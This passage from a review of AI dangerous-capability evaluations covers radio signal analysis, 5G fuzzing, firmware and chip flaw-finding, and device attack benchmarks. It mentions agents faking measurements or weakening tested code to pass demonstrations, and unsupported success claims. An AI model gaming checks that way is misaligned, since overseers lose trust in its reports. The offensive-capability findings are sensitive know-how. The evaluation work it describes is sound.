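The agents also received different feedback. In RadioBench, Claude Code and Codex could repair a script after running it in MATLAB, but they worked only in software. The *LoopHIL* agents had a real transmitter and receiver even in the baseline, so they could transmit, inspect what arrived and try again.

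The two papers also tested different models. RadioBench's coding agents used Qwen3.7-Max, while *LoopHIL* included the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the framework, Opus 5.5 completed all four tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed three. Running those two models on RadioBench, with and without a receiver for feedback, would show how much each difference matters. Until then, neither baseline is a good estimate of what current models can do with radio in general.

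Both studies also test engineering rather than attack. The tasks specify which signal the agent should produce, and the receiver is set up to accept it. An attacker may first have to work out a device's protocol from the signals it sends. The scores measure the ability to build a correct signal, which is useful to that attacker, but not the ability to work out which signal to build.

### Interpreting recorded signals

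*EMRB* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to that missing work. The benchmark gives a model a file of raw radio samples and up to 15 turns to write and run analysis code. It has 200 problems at five levels of difficulty. At the easier levels, the prompt includes a rough summary of the signals in the file. At the two hardest levels, the model has to find the signals itself, and the file may contain several overlapping transmissions.

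Overall scores for the 14 models ranged from 24.1% to 78.9%. GPT-5.5 came top, just ahead of Grok 4.5. The average fell steadily with difficulty:

| Level | Work required | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure frequency, strength and signal type | 84.9% |
| 2 | Choose a suitable method of measurement | 72.3% |
| 3 | Apply communication theory | 68.7% |
| 4 | Separate and analyse several signals | 53.1% |
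| 5 | Turn the analysis into a system design | 21.2% |

Much of the decline resembles the chain in RadioBench, but in reverse. If a model misidentifies the type of signal, its estimates of the data rate and signal quality will be wrong too. The models averaged only 43% on one fourth-level question type, which required a well-known formula for a channel's capacity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to wrong inputs to the formula, since the models often took the bandwidth or noise from the wrong part of a crowded recording.

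Low scores at the fifth level might also mean that the problems were unfair. To check, the team wrote a conventional analysis program of about 1,000 lines, which received only the recording and the question. It scored 75.7% at that level, while the best model scored 39.8%. So the recordings contain the information that the models missed. The team has no scores from human experts, so the benchmark can't show how a model compares with a radio engineer.

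The team's ReconPilot method, a simple fixed workflow, closed part of the gap. It gives the model a map of the occupied frequencies before it starts and makes it review its answers before it submits them. ReconPilot raised three models' overall scores by 3.8 to 17.6 points, and the strongest of them, GPT-5.5, gained the least. But the map alone lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score at the fifth level from 28.3% to 11.0%. The map seems to have led the model to list signals it couldn't separate.

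All the *EMRB* recordings are synthetic and contain textbook signal types with simple background noise, whereas real recordings also contain echoes and flaws introduced by cheap hardware. A model can also score well without working out what any message means, so the benchmark covers only the early part of studying an unfamiliar protocol.

A little extra training can greatly improve a model's results on narrow signal tasks. In *Seeing Radio*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned radio signals into pictures and asked a general vision-language model to recognise 57 kinds of modulation, the ways a radio wave can carry data. Its accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 90% after light training on the task. A poor score from a model without such training is therefore weak evidence about what someone could do with a model whose weights they can download and modify.

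In practice, an analyst also has to decide where to listen. *RF-Agent* (2026) describes a language agent that chooses what a receiver should examine next and when it has enough evidence to stop. Ordinary software operates the receiver, and separate audits check the agent's evidence and its decision to stop. This design suits safe testing because the agent only receives signals.

### Security tests over the air

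Radio security tests are rarer, and some that involve a language model don't measure what it can do alone. *WiFiPenTester* (2026) describes a system for authorised tests of Wi-Fi networks, in which the model ranks possible targets and helps write the report. A person approves every active step to avoid disrupting other people's devices, and conventional tools carry it out. Any success therefore depends on the person and the tools as much as on the model.

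The same project shows why ordinary cyber tests seldom reach the radio layer. Its software ran in a virtual machine, where a laptop's Wi-Fi appears as a wired connection, so the team had to attach a separate wireless adapter to work with the radio traffic itself. In a typical cyber range, the whole network is virtual, so an agent has no radio to use.

The most informative security test uses 5G phones. *5UGUE* (Hua, Udeshi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent control of fuzzing, which means sending a device malformed inputs to see whether any make it fail. Earlier projects used language models for one part of this work, such as writing test inputs for Zigbee devices. The 5UGUE agent planned the tests, ran them over a radio link, read the results and chose what to try next. Existing software handled the link, so the agent didn't need to carry out the chain that RadioBench tests.

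The targets were five phones with modems from two manufacturers. A crash counted only if a separate program found it in the phone's diagnostic log, so an agent could not earn credit by falsely claiming a crash.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent caused an average of 21 crashes per phone in each run, compared with 1.2 for an established fuzzing program without AI. The older program found none on two of the phones, although it had 150 minutes per run and the agent usually needed less. But many of the crashes were repeats. When Hua and colleagues added up the best runs and counted only distinct crashes, the agent had 31 and the older program had 6. This roughly fivefold difference is a better measure of the agent's advantage than the 17-fold difference in the raw averages.

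The team called a crash novel if it couldn't be found in public sources, so a "novel" crash could already be known to the manufacturer. The agent found 46 distinct crashes across all the experiments, and the manufacturers said that other researchers had already reported 44 of them. The remaining two were serious flaws in commercial phones that the manufacturer had not known about. The confirmed harm was denial of service, in which an attack knocks out the modem. The study did not show that the agent could read messages or take over a phone.

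Scores depended heavily on the tools and the model. On one phone, with the same model, the average number of crashes rose from 7.2 to 32.2 as the team improved the scaffold. When Hua and colleagues compared six models on that phone, Kimi K2.6 averaged 35.8 crashes at about $4 per run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced slightly fewer crashes than Kimi but a larger number of distinct ones. Kimi's weights are public, so a low score from a proprietary model would have been little reassurance. All six models came out between February and June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra.

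Public information also helped. When the team restricted the agent's access to outside sources, only one of five runs caused any crash. After the team rewrote the agent's instructions, the average on the same phone recovered to 17.4 crashes, although two of the five new runs still found nothing. On a phone with little public documentation, the restricted agent with the new instructions averaged 22.2 crashes, compared with 11.6 for the original agent with full access. An evaluator who stopped after the first restricted runs would have concluded that the model could do almost nothing without the web.

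Hua and colleagues adapted the system to a Bluetooth development board with small changes to its tools and instructions. It found an average of 1.6 distinct crashes per run and eight distinct crashes in total, three of which the team couldn't reproduce. This shows that the approach isn't limited to 5G, but results from one board are weak evidence about Bluetooth products in general. There appears to be no public security evaluation of language-model agents on satellite links.

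## Firmware and chip design tasks

An agent can read firmware and chip designs as files on an ordinary computer, so tests on them are easier to run than radio tests. In some tests, the agent has to find flaws in the files, and in others it has to write code that works or resists attack. Most of these tests don't use the physical device.

### What the agent receives and returns

A firmware image is the complete software of a device, usually in compiled form, so an agent that receives one has to reverse-engineer the programs in it. If the agent receives source code or a register-transfer level (RTL) description instead, it can also read the developers' comments and the names they gave to variables and signals. In writing tasks, the agent produces code from a specification.

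| Task | The agent receives | The agent returns | How evaluators check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in a firmware image | A device's programs, scripts and settings files | Suspected flaws, with supporting evidence | Experts examine a sample |
| Find flaws in source code or a chip design | Firmware source code or RTL code | Suspected flaws, sometimes with a test that demonstrates each one | Maintainers judge them, or evaluators compare them with a list of known flaws |
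| Write secure code | A list of required functions | RTL or firmware code | Simulations test its functions and its protections |
| Write control firmware | A description of how a device should behave | Working firmware | Hidden tests run it on an emulated board |
| Reason about physical attacks | Written questions | Answers, explanations and short programs | An answer key, test cases and a grading model |

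Answers are hardest to check when an agent looks for flaws in a real product, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. Experts can examine the agent's reports to estimate precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. To measure recall, the share of real flaws that the agent reports, evaluators need a list to compare against. They can plant flaws themselves, or test an old version of the code and use the flaws that developers have since fixed as the list.

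### Why a crash is a poor signal

Software tests can often avoid expert judgement by counting crashes, as the study of 5G phones did with modems, but many flaws in firmware and chips never cause a crash. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for datacentre chips. Its firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller had permission to issue them. The chip carried out the commands normally, so a grader that looked only for crashes would have missed the flaw. Of 34 known Caliptra flaws the team studied, 15 involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or similar errors of trust.

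Chip designs have the same problem. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting that should lock after it is written once. In code from a language model, the lock blocked changes through the main route to the setting but not through a second route. The design passed its read and write tests because none of them tried to change the locked setting through the second route.

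Some protections look like mistakes. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, checks certain values twice in a row so that a single electrical disturbance cannot skip the check. An agent unfamiliar with the design may report the second check as useless, or overlook a place where it is missing. Running the program normally won't reveal the omission, because the second check has no effect in ordinary operation.

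A crash can also be harmless, because many embedded systems have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the chip when its software stops responding. MacDonald and colleagues therefore told their agents to report a crash only if it could give an attacker lasting control or corrupt something that survives the restart. Grading this kind of code requires knowing what the device must never allow, which differs between projects.

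### Alerts from router firmware

The largest of these tests on compiled firmware used 49 images from four makers of home networking equipment. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FirmHive, the system built to analyse them. The images contain about 64,000 files, far more than one agent can keep track of. A flaw may also involve several files. For example, a web page may pass a user's input to a script, which passes it to a compiled program.

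FirmHive starts with one agent that looks through the top-level folders and creates other agents to examine what it finds. Those agents can create more, down to agents that each examine a single function in a program. Each agent takes at most 30 steps and returns its findings to the agent that created it. A shared store lets the system connect evidence from different files. The agents read and disassemble the software but never run it.

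The team compared FirmHive with three other ways of organising agents, all using the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. On the hardest task, finding complete paths from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, the averages per image were:

| System | Alerts | Reasoning steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.1 | 47 | 0.21 million |
| Fixed team of agents | 1.4 | 290 | 2.36 million |
| Team with a central coordinator | 2.1 | 430 | 2.06 million |
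| FirmHive | 36.8 | 5,007 | 17.43 million |

With the same model, the number of alerts varied by a factor of more than 30, depending on the scaffold and the effort it allowed. FirmHive's alerts were also more accurate, with 82% correct in a manual check across five firmware tasks, compared with 25% for the single agent and 42% for the coordinated team. The single agent usually stopped early, so its score is weak evidence of what the model could find with more elicitation.

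FirmHive also raised more alerts than two older programs that do not use a language model. It raised 1,802, compared with 1,109 for Mango and 644 for SaTC. But Mango and SaTC look for only two classes of flaw in compiled programs, and in those classes FirmHive raised 1,206 alerts, about 9% more than Mango. Most of its lead came from other kinds of flaw, including weaknesses in the devices' web pages.

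The 1,802 alerts are suspected flaws. Zhang and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 and judged 142 to be real, a precision of 71%. They judged 42 to be false and reported no verdict on the other 16. If the sample is representative, roughly 1,280 of the alerts were real. Mango's precision was 48%, so FirmHive's lead over Mango was probably larger in real flaws than in alerts.

Home networking equipment is a fairly easy embedded system for an agent to explore, because its firmware has folders, scripts and web pages much like an ordinary server's. A simple thermostat's firmware may be a single compiled program with no files. The firmware images also come from a public collection that researchers have used since 2020, so the models may have seen descriptions of some of the flaws during training.

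### Planted flaws in chip designs

Hardware security competitions offer a cleaner way to measure recall. In HackTheSilicon, a series that has attracted more than 1,600 participants since 2018, the organisers plant flaws in an open-source chip design and contestants try to find them. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on three of the 2025 contests. All three used OpenTitan and together contained 50 planted flaws in components such as encryption engines and memory controllers.

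The models found between 75% and 83% of the flaws, but they had the unusual advantage that the original design is public. A contestant can compare it with the altered version and look only at the differences. The best result came from a set-up that gave the model only those differences. In the other three set-ups, the model received the altered code and a search tool that could retrieve the original.

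To weaken this shortcut, the team renamed signals, rearranged logic and added harmless differences in parts of the code, then used software to check that each rewritten part was equivalent to the code it replaced. The table shows results for the set-up with only the differences and for one that combined code search with a catalogue of common hardware weaknesses.

| Set-up | Flaws found, original code | Flaws found, fully disguised code | Precision, original code | Precision, fully disguised code |
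|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences only | 83.3% | 54.3% | 67.2% | 15.5% |
| Code search and catalogue | 77.1% | 48.9% | 69.2% | 15.3% |

More than five out of six reports on disguised code were false alarms. Disguising 10% of the code cut precision by about half. Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were comparing text rather than reasoning about security.

The fall in precision is good evidence that the original scores were inflated, but the conclusion is too strong. The models still found about half of the flaws in fully disguised code. The disguise also added many harmless differences for the models to examine. These could mislead a competent analyst too, and the team did not test human experts on the same code. A more direct test would remove the original design.

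### Real flaws in roots of trust

MacDonald and colleagues ran such a test in November 2026 on code with no clean version for comparison. Their system, Mjolnir, looks for flaws in the firmware and chip designs of roots of trust. The agents had no web access and saw only one version of each project, without its development history.

Mjolnir begins with an agent that surveys the project and summarises which inputs each part trusts and which odd-looking features are deliberate. Every agent that looks for or judges flaws also receives a short threat model, which describes what the project protects and from whom. Separate agents then examine each source file and propose flaws. Another merges duplicates, and a sceptical reviewer tries to reject what remains. An agent then writes a test to demonstrate each flaw that survives, and the reviewer examines the result.

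An agent could fake such a demonstration by weakening the code it was meant to test, much as small models faked measurements on the *LoopHIL* radio bench. A program therefore checks that the agent changed only test code, and the reviewer rejects tests that replace the component being tested with an imitation. The test runs in the project's own tools, so maintainers can repeat it.

To measure recall, the team took a March 2026 version of Caliptra's core firmware and listed 34 security flaws that developers later fixed. Both Gemini models in this comparison had a training cutoff in March, before any of the fixes. For each model, the table compares Mjolnir with the best of four simpler single-agent set-ups.

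| Kind of flaw | Known flaws | Mjolnir, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Best single agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mjolnir, Gemini 4 Argon | Best single agent, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in a security advisory | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fixed without an advisory | 22 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Missing extra protection | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 12 |

Changing the model made a larger difference than changing the scaffold. A single agent with Argon found more flaws than Mjolnir with Flash. Mjolnir led the single agents by three flaws with one model and five with the other, but each figure comes from a single scan, and results vary a lot between scans. The team scanned Caliptra's runtime firmware, one part of the core firmware, five times with Flash, and 16 of the 25 distinct issues turned up only once. Mjolnir's advantage is therefore plausible but not precisely measured,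 and repeated scans would probably find more of the 34.

Most of the flaws that both versions of Mjolnir missed depended on requirements in outside standards or on what the hardware keeps after a restart. Both kinds of flaw would be hard to notice from the firmware alone.

### How many new flaws Mjolnir found

Mjolnir also scanned six current targets totaling 72,200 lines of code. Five were firmware, and the sixth was the top-level RTL code for an OpenTitan chip. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security flaws.

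| Target | Scans | Findings confirmed | Findings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 9, with three models | 37 | 2 |
| Caliptra control-unit firmware | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Caliptra identity component | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenTitan boot firmware | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenTitan chip design | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenPRoT server firmware | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The number of distinct flaws is probably below 64, because the team did not remove duplicates from the 37 findings in the nine scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware. Three of those scans, with Flash, produced 24 confirmed findings but only about 16 distinct issues. However, maintainers labelled 12 of the roughly 68 findings from Argon and confirmed 10 of them, so the rest may include many real flaws.

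The team's definition of a security flaw is also broad. It includes missing protections that the project requires, even if an attacker would need some further ability, such as physical access, to exploit the gap. On the 56 findings that more than one reviewer labelled, agreement was no better than chance, mainly because one reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could use the flaw on its own. The team settled 26 disputed cases itself and accepted 20 of them. Without the disputed cases, Mjolnir's precision with Flash would still be perfect, but it would be based on 18 findings instead of 24.

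Even with these qualifications, the results remove much of the doubt that *AttackonCTF* raised, because agents could not have found previously unreported flaws by comparing against a clean original. The five confirmed flaws in the OpenTitan chip design matter most, since such mistakes are permanent once the chip is made. All five came from one scan of one design, so they show that current agents can find such flaws but not how often they do.

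### Correct finds that the reviewer dismissed

The final scores leave out some of the flaws the models found. In the test with 34 known flaws, Mjolnir's agents correctly identified 18 using Flash, but its review stages wrongly dismissed eight of them. The first review dismissed seven before any agent had tried to demonstrate them, and the last review dismissed the eighth, which later received a public advisory.

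With Argon, the agents identified 19 of the flaws and the reviewer dismissed only two. The two models were therefore almost equal at noticing flaws. The stronger model's lead in the final count, 17 against 10, came almost entirely from better judgement about which findings to keep.

The reviewer's strictness also varied on Caliptra's runtime firmware. All three models proposed similar numbers of possible flaws, but the first review closed 47% of them with Argon, 71% with Flash and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet ended up averaging one finding per scan, but this doesn't show that it noticed fewer flaws. FirmHive had a similar problem. Its team checked 100 alerts that the system had dismissed and found that 26 were real.

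Strict review suits maintainers, who have little time for false reports, but it can hide a model's ability in a dangerous capability evaluation. The simplest single-agent set-ups examined one file at a time and produced far more findings than Mjolnir. One averaged 33 per scan, and maintainers confirmed nine of the 12 they sampled. This suggests about 25 real findings per scan, compared with eight for Mjolnir using the same model, although the simpler set-up did not merge duplicates.

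A Mjolnir scan with Flash cost about $180, while the single-agent scans cost less than $5. MacDonald and colleagues did not test what 40 single-agent scans would find for the price of one Mjolnir scan. To measure how much a model can find, an evaluator should make that comparison and also score the discarded findings.

### Writing secure code

A model that can find a flaw may still introduce the same flaw in its own code. HardSecBench tests whether models write secure code, using 924 tasks in RTL and firmware-level C that cover 76 categories of weakness. Each task has one list of requirements for what the code must do and another for the protections it should include. The model receives only the first list, and tests run in simulation then check the code against both.

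Across 18 models, code from a single attempt met 74% to 94% of the functional requirements but only 28% to 43% of the security requirements. Another model then helped fix functional mistakes for up to five rounds without mentioning security. Functional scores rose to between 93% and 98%, but security scores rose only to between 37% and 46%. Broken code therefore doesn't explain most of the missing protections.

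Chen and colleagues found that even a general reminder about security produced notable gains, so low security scores here don't mean that the models lack the knowledge. The benchmark measures what a model does when nobody asks for security, which matters to a company that uses AI to design a product. The scores are weak evidence about whether the same model could help someone attack that product.

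The main results also come from 2025 models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored highest after one attempt, powered the agents that wrote the tasks, and that may have favoured it. Experts audited 100 of the tasks and found them largely sound, but such an audit can't rule out a bias towards one model's habits.

### Writing firmware for an emulated board

Changing how a device behaves, whether for repair or harm, requires working firmware. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* tests agents on writing firmware for ordinary control tasks. Its 420 runs used an emulated ESP32, a cheap and widely used chip for connected devices. The agent receives a plain description of the device's behaviour, writes the firmware and submits it. Hidden tests then check the code and run it with a simulated machine that responds to its commands.

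The five tasks get steadily harder. In the first, the firmware keeps the level in a tank within limits. The second introduces a heated chamber that responds slowly, so the firmware has to switch the heat off early. The third controls a pressure vessel that must never build pressure while its door is open. The fourth combines filling and heating, and the fifth runs a timed sequence of filtering, settling and draining that has to recover from interruptions.

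Each model had three runs at every task under each of four feedback conditions. With no feedback, the agent had a single attempt per run and no testing tools. With self-testing, the main condition, it could build and test its firmware but had to decide when to submit. In the other two conditions, it could resubmit after learning either whether it had passed or exactly what had gone wrong. The table gives the number of passes out of 15.

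| Model | No feedback | Self-testing | Pass or fail | Full details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Self-testing made surprisingly little difference. An agent can write tests that pass but leave out an important case, such as what the device should do when a sensor stops reporting. Detailed outside feedback helped some of the weaker models much more, including the 35B and 9B versions of Qwen. With 15 runs per cell, only differences of about seven passes or more are likely to be reliable, and the overall ranking is more reliable than any comparison between neighbouring columns.

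In the main condition, only GPT-5.4 solved the filtering task, in two of its three runs. The 27B Qwen model passed nine of its 15 runs on a single consumer graphics card. Anyone can download that model, so people can get useful help writing firmware without access to a company's service. GPT-5.4 nearly mastered the suite, and OpenAI's current models, which are several versions newer, would probably do better.

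### What emulation leaves out

The emulated ESP32 receives its sensor readings as lines of text. On a real board, a sensor might produce a changing voltage that the firmware has to measure, and electrical noise could make the reading jump. The benchmark also leaves out variable communication delays, unstable behaviour at start-up and interactions between the chip's components. Firmware that passes all the hidden tests could still fail on a real board for any of these reasons.

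The suite is also narrow in ways unrelated to emulation. It includes no radio protocols, storage or power management, and the agent writes new firmware rather than modifying a sealed product. A high score is evidence of skill in control programming, which is one part of embedded work.

Testing on emulated hardware can make false flaws look real and prevent real flaws from being demonstrated. In one Mjolnir scan, an agent demonstrated a flaw on emulated Caliptra hardware, but two maintainers rejected it because the real hardware blocks the access it requires. In other scans, maintainers confirmed three flaws that Mjolnir could not demonstrate because the test software could not reproduce the necessary conditions. A grader that relied only on demonstrations would have accepted the false flaw and missed the three real ones.

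Running the code still helped. In the scan that produced the false flaw, an attempt to demonstrate a different finding revealed a safeguard the reviewer had overlooked, and Mjolnir withdrew that finding. The team suggests running future tests on reprogrammable chips, which can imitate a design in real circuitry. This would reproduce more of the hardware's behaviour than simulating a single block, but would make the tests somewhat harder to repeat.

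### Physical attacks on chips

Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT all require protections against side-channel and fault-injection attacks, two kinds of physical attack that receive particular attention in chip security. A side-channel attack works out a secret from signals such as the chip's power consumption or timing while it runs. A fault-injection attack disturbs the chip so that it makes a mistake the attacker can use. Mjolnir checks the three projects' code for missing protections, but it mounts no physical attacks and cannot show that a gap would matter on a real chip.

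*CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about this field. Of its 380 items, 80 cover side channels, 51 cover fault injection, and the rest cover related topics such as countermeasures and certification. Some items are multiple-choice, and others require the model to diagnose an engineering problem, judge a security claim, or write a short program. The 11 models tested had no access to tools or hardware.

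The best models scored about 85% on the side-channel items and 82% on fault injection, averages that cover very different kinds of work. The top score was 98.6% on multiple choice across all topics and 58.8% when models had to judge a security claim and justify the verdict. Across the 11 models, 88.5% of verdicts were correct, but the reasons given for those correct verdicts earned only 53.4% of the available marks. Grading the verdicts alone would have made the models look much more competent.

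The diagnosis questions are closer to laboratory work because they describe a measurement and the model must explain what went wrong. The five leading models earned 87% of the marks for explaining how something works, but about 75% for identifying a likely cause and how to check it. They did equally poorly on numerical estimates. Someone at a workbench would depend heavily on diagnosis and estimation, since textbooks already explain the basic methods.

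The models also did worse on programming tasks that were closer to hardware. Across all the models, the success rate was 81% on analysis programs in Python and 55% on C programs for a small embedded chip. The tasks also differed in language and subject, so the gap can't be attributed to hardware alone. The scores come from a single attempt, without the feedback that helped agents so much on the radio bench.

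Zhou and colleagues know of no earlier measurement of how reliable language models are in this work, and they say their own benchmark tests reasoning about a device rather than behaviour on hardware. It therefore doesn't show whether an agent could collect a usable measurement from a real chip, notice that the equipment was at fault and adjust it. An ordinary emulator can't test this either, because it reproduces what a chip computes but not the power it draws. The benchmark also gives no estimate of uplift, because no people took part.

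## Phones, routers and other connected devices

An attacker usually faces a whole product, not just its firmware or chip design. They could get into a wireless thermostat through its radio, the connectors on its circuit board, its phone app or the manufacturer's servers. Together these make up its attack surface, which is every point where an outsider can send data in or get data out. A whole-device test gives an agent the finished product and a goal, and the agent must decide which of these points to try.

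### How a whole device differs from its parts

A flaw in one component may be harmless in the finished product because the manufacturer has disabled the feature that contains it or because an attacker's input can't reach it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* (June 2026), which describes a benchmark that includes physical devices, similarly distinguishes finding a flaw from completing an attack. A high score on firmware files can therefore overstate what a model could do to the device.

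Testing an agent on firmware alone can also understate the danger. Suppose a thermostat obeys every command from the manufacturer's servers, and the servers never check whether the person using the app owns the thermostat. A stranger can then turn up the heating even though the thermostat is working as designed. An agent that sees only the thermostat's firmware cannot find this flaw.

Component tests also leave out the work of deciding where to look. An evaluator who provides a single source file has already made that decision for the agent, but it is a large part of the job on a phone full of apps, radios and background services.

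Automated tools for whole devices lag behind those for websites. Bhatt and Balaji Reddy (2026) explain in *Multi-agent, Multi-protocol IoT Exploitation And Trace Generation* that existing security agents rely on the standard interfaces that websites have. Consumer devices use many protocols and kinds of firmware, and testers may need to set up an emulator first. Irregular instead keeps racks of real devices, which it can reset to the same state before each run.

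### What a FrontierCyber challenge contains

FrontierCyber covers software, databases and networks as well as physical phones and routers. Every challenge has an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system under attack, including its version, settings and installed apps. These details matter because one more default app can open or close a route of attack. The objective is a security outcome, such as reading someone's messages or keeping access after a restart. The configuration sets where the agent starts and what resources it has, including tools, credentials, information and a limit on time or tokens.

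In one challenge, the agent must copy a file from the Downloads folder of a physical phone. It starts with the access of an ordinary app that has requested no special permissions. In harder challenges, it starts outside the phone and can only send it a text message or join the same network.

Irregular builds its challenges without planting flaws or knowing a solution. This prevents a model from succeeding by remembering a published answer, except in some separately labelled challenges that use old versions with known flaws. But failure is ambiguous, because a particular phone may not be exploitable from a particular starting point. A model that solves 40% of the suite may have solved nearly all the solvable challenges, or only half of them.

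To prove success, the agent has to recover a hidden value that the system reveals only when the attack has worked. The agent gets no credit for merely claiming success, which removes most of the problem with unsupported claims that *LoopHIL* found on the radio bench.

Other markers show partial progress. Irregular might install an app with a unique name on a phone and then ask an agent to attack the phone through its browser, which has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the agent has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the objective. The method can miss progress if the model doesn't write the name where evaluators can read it.

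Experts, helped by a scoring agent, also examine the attempts and give separate credit for steps such as finding a real flaw or building one part of an attack. This is valuable for testing attacks on devices, which may need to exploit several flaws in a row. But Irregular's published results for individual models count only full solutions.

### Why the results carry a date

Updates to phones and routers can make a challenge harder, and a newly published flaw can make it easier because the agent no longer has to discover it. Irregular therefore freezes the suite into dated snapshots that fix the challenges, versions and scoring rules. It considers two models comparable only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time, since even a phone that isn't updated gets easier to attack as knowledge about it spreads.

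Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%). In a later comparison, it solved 34 of 226 (15%). The set of challenges had changed, so the rise doesn't show that the model improved.

### A difficulty score borrowed from software

When evaluators plant a flaw, they know roughly how hard it is to find. Irregular has to predict difficulty instead, and it sorts challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands before any model runs. For software, it bases the prediction on factors such as how readable the code is, how closely experts have already examined it and how many steps an attack would probably need.

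For a device, the prediction starts from the closest piece of software that Irregular can score. This is the browser if the attack begins with a web link, and the relevant part of the operating system if it begins over Wi-Fi or NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payment. Irregular then multiplies that score by separate factors for the route, the objective and the device's setting. In symbols, with D for the device challenge's difficulty and B for the software score:

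D = B × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Irregular gives no values for the three multipliers. Their errors compound, so if each were 25% too high, the final score would be almost double what it should be (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

Multiplying also assumes that each factor has the same proportional effect regardless of the others, which is doubtful. For an agent confined to one app, reading messages may be much harder than reading a downloaded file, but for an agent that controls the whole phone, the two may be equally easy.

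A larger assumption is that a device task is a harder version of some software task. This is reasonable for a phone's browser, which closely resembles a browser on a laptop. It is weaker for Wi-Fi, because the radio chip runs its own firmware, separate from the operating system's code. A timing error that only a receiver can detect may have no software equivalent.

Irregular corrects its predictions after each run by comparing them with what the models achieved. These corrections should improve the scores, but they could hide a weakness specific to devices. If models solved fewer device challenges than software challenges in the same band, the multipliers might be too small, or the models might be worse at device challenges. Raising the multipliers would remove the mismatch in either case.

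### GPT-6 Astra's results

In September 2026, Irregular reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, two and a half times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol solved on the same snapshot.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

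The gain is large in every band below Elite and is better evidence of progress than a perfect score on old flaws would be. The newer model also found several previously unknown flaws that its predecessor missed. If both models had the same price per token, its successful runs would have cost substantially less than its predecessor's.

The difficulty bands look unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular doesn't say how many challenges each band contains. If each has about 70, a gap of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance, but even then the Medium and Hard labels would be a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for a model.

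The Elite result is based on few challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 solutions imply at least 195 challenges in the lower three bands, which leaves about 30 for Elite. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That is a fair summary, but the same model later solved AISI's hardened company network, so success against defended systems may depend heavily on the kind of system.

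### How much of this concerns devices

Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't break down results by type of target, so the total doesn't show how well the model attacks devices. If 50 of the 226 challenges involved devices, for example, the model could have solved almost any number of them, from none to all 50, and still reached its total of 86. Its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol could also have come mostly from challenges involving databases and browsers.

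The case studies give some evidence about phones. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. The model practised on its own test data before touching the target message. GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier found a flaw in several current phones from one large manufacturer that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. Irregular describes that model's approach as systematic, first listing the installed apps and then examining one system component after another.

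Both attacks start from an app already on the phone, and the work consists of reading and testing software, much as it would on a laptop. Neither attack involves a radio signal, radio chip firmware or a connector inside the phone. They are good evidence that models can attack a phone's software, but weak evidence about its hardware. Irregular has published no case study of a router.

Phones are unusual among connected devices because their makers spend heavily on security and send frequent updates. A cheap camera may have few defences and receive no updates. A model that can find a new flaw in a current phone may easily find one in the camera's software. But it may struggle if the camera's only documentation is in a language or format that was rare in its training data, or if the attack has to go through a radio protocol that no standard tool supports.

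Irregular also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when a task required quick, time-sensitive decisions or consistent reasoning over a long period. The assessment didn't measure how much of this weakness would remain on a device, where an agent can often write a program to handle the timing.

The suite may eventually resolve some of this, since Irregular listed embedded systems and peripheral hardware as future additions, with attack surfaces spread across firmware, local interfaces, sensors, radios, companion apps and nearby systems. It also promised a fuller report on the challenges, scoring and results. The September results mention neither the additions nor the report, and neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

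### Agents in the smart home

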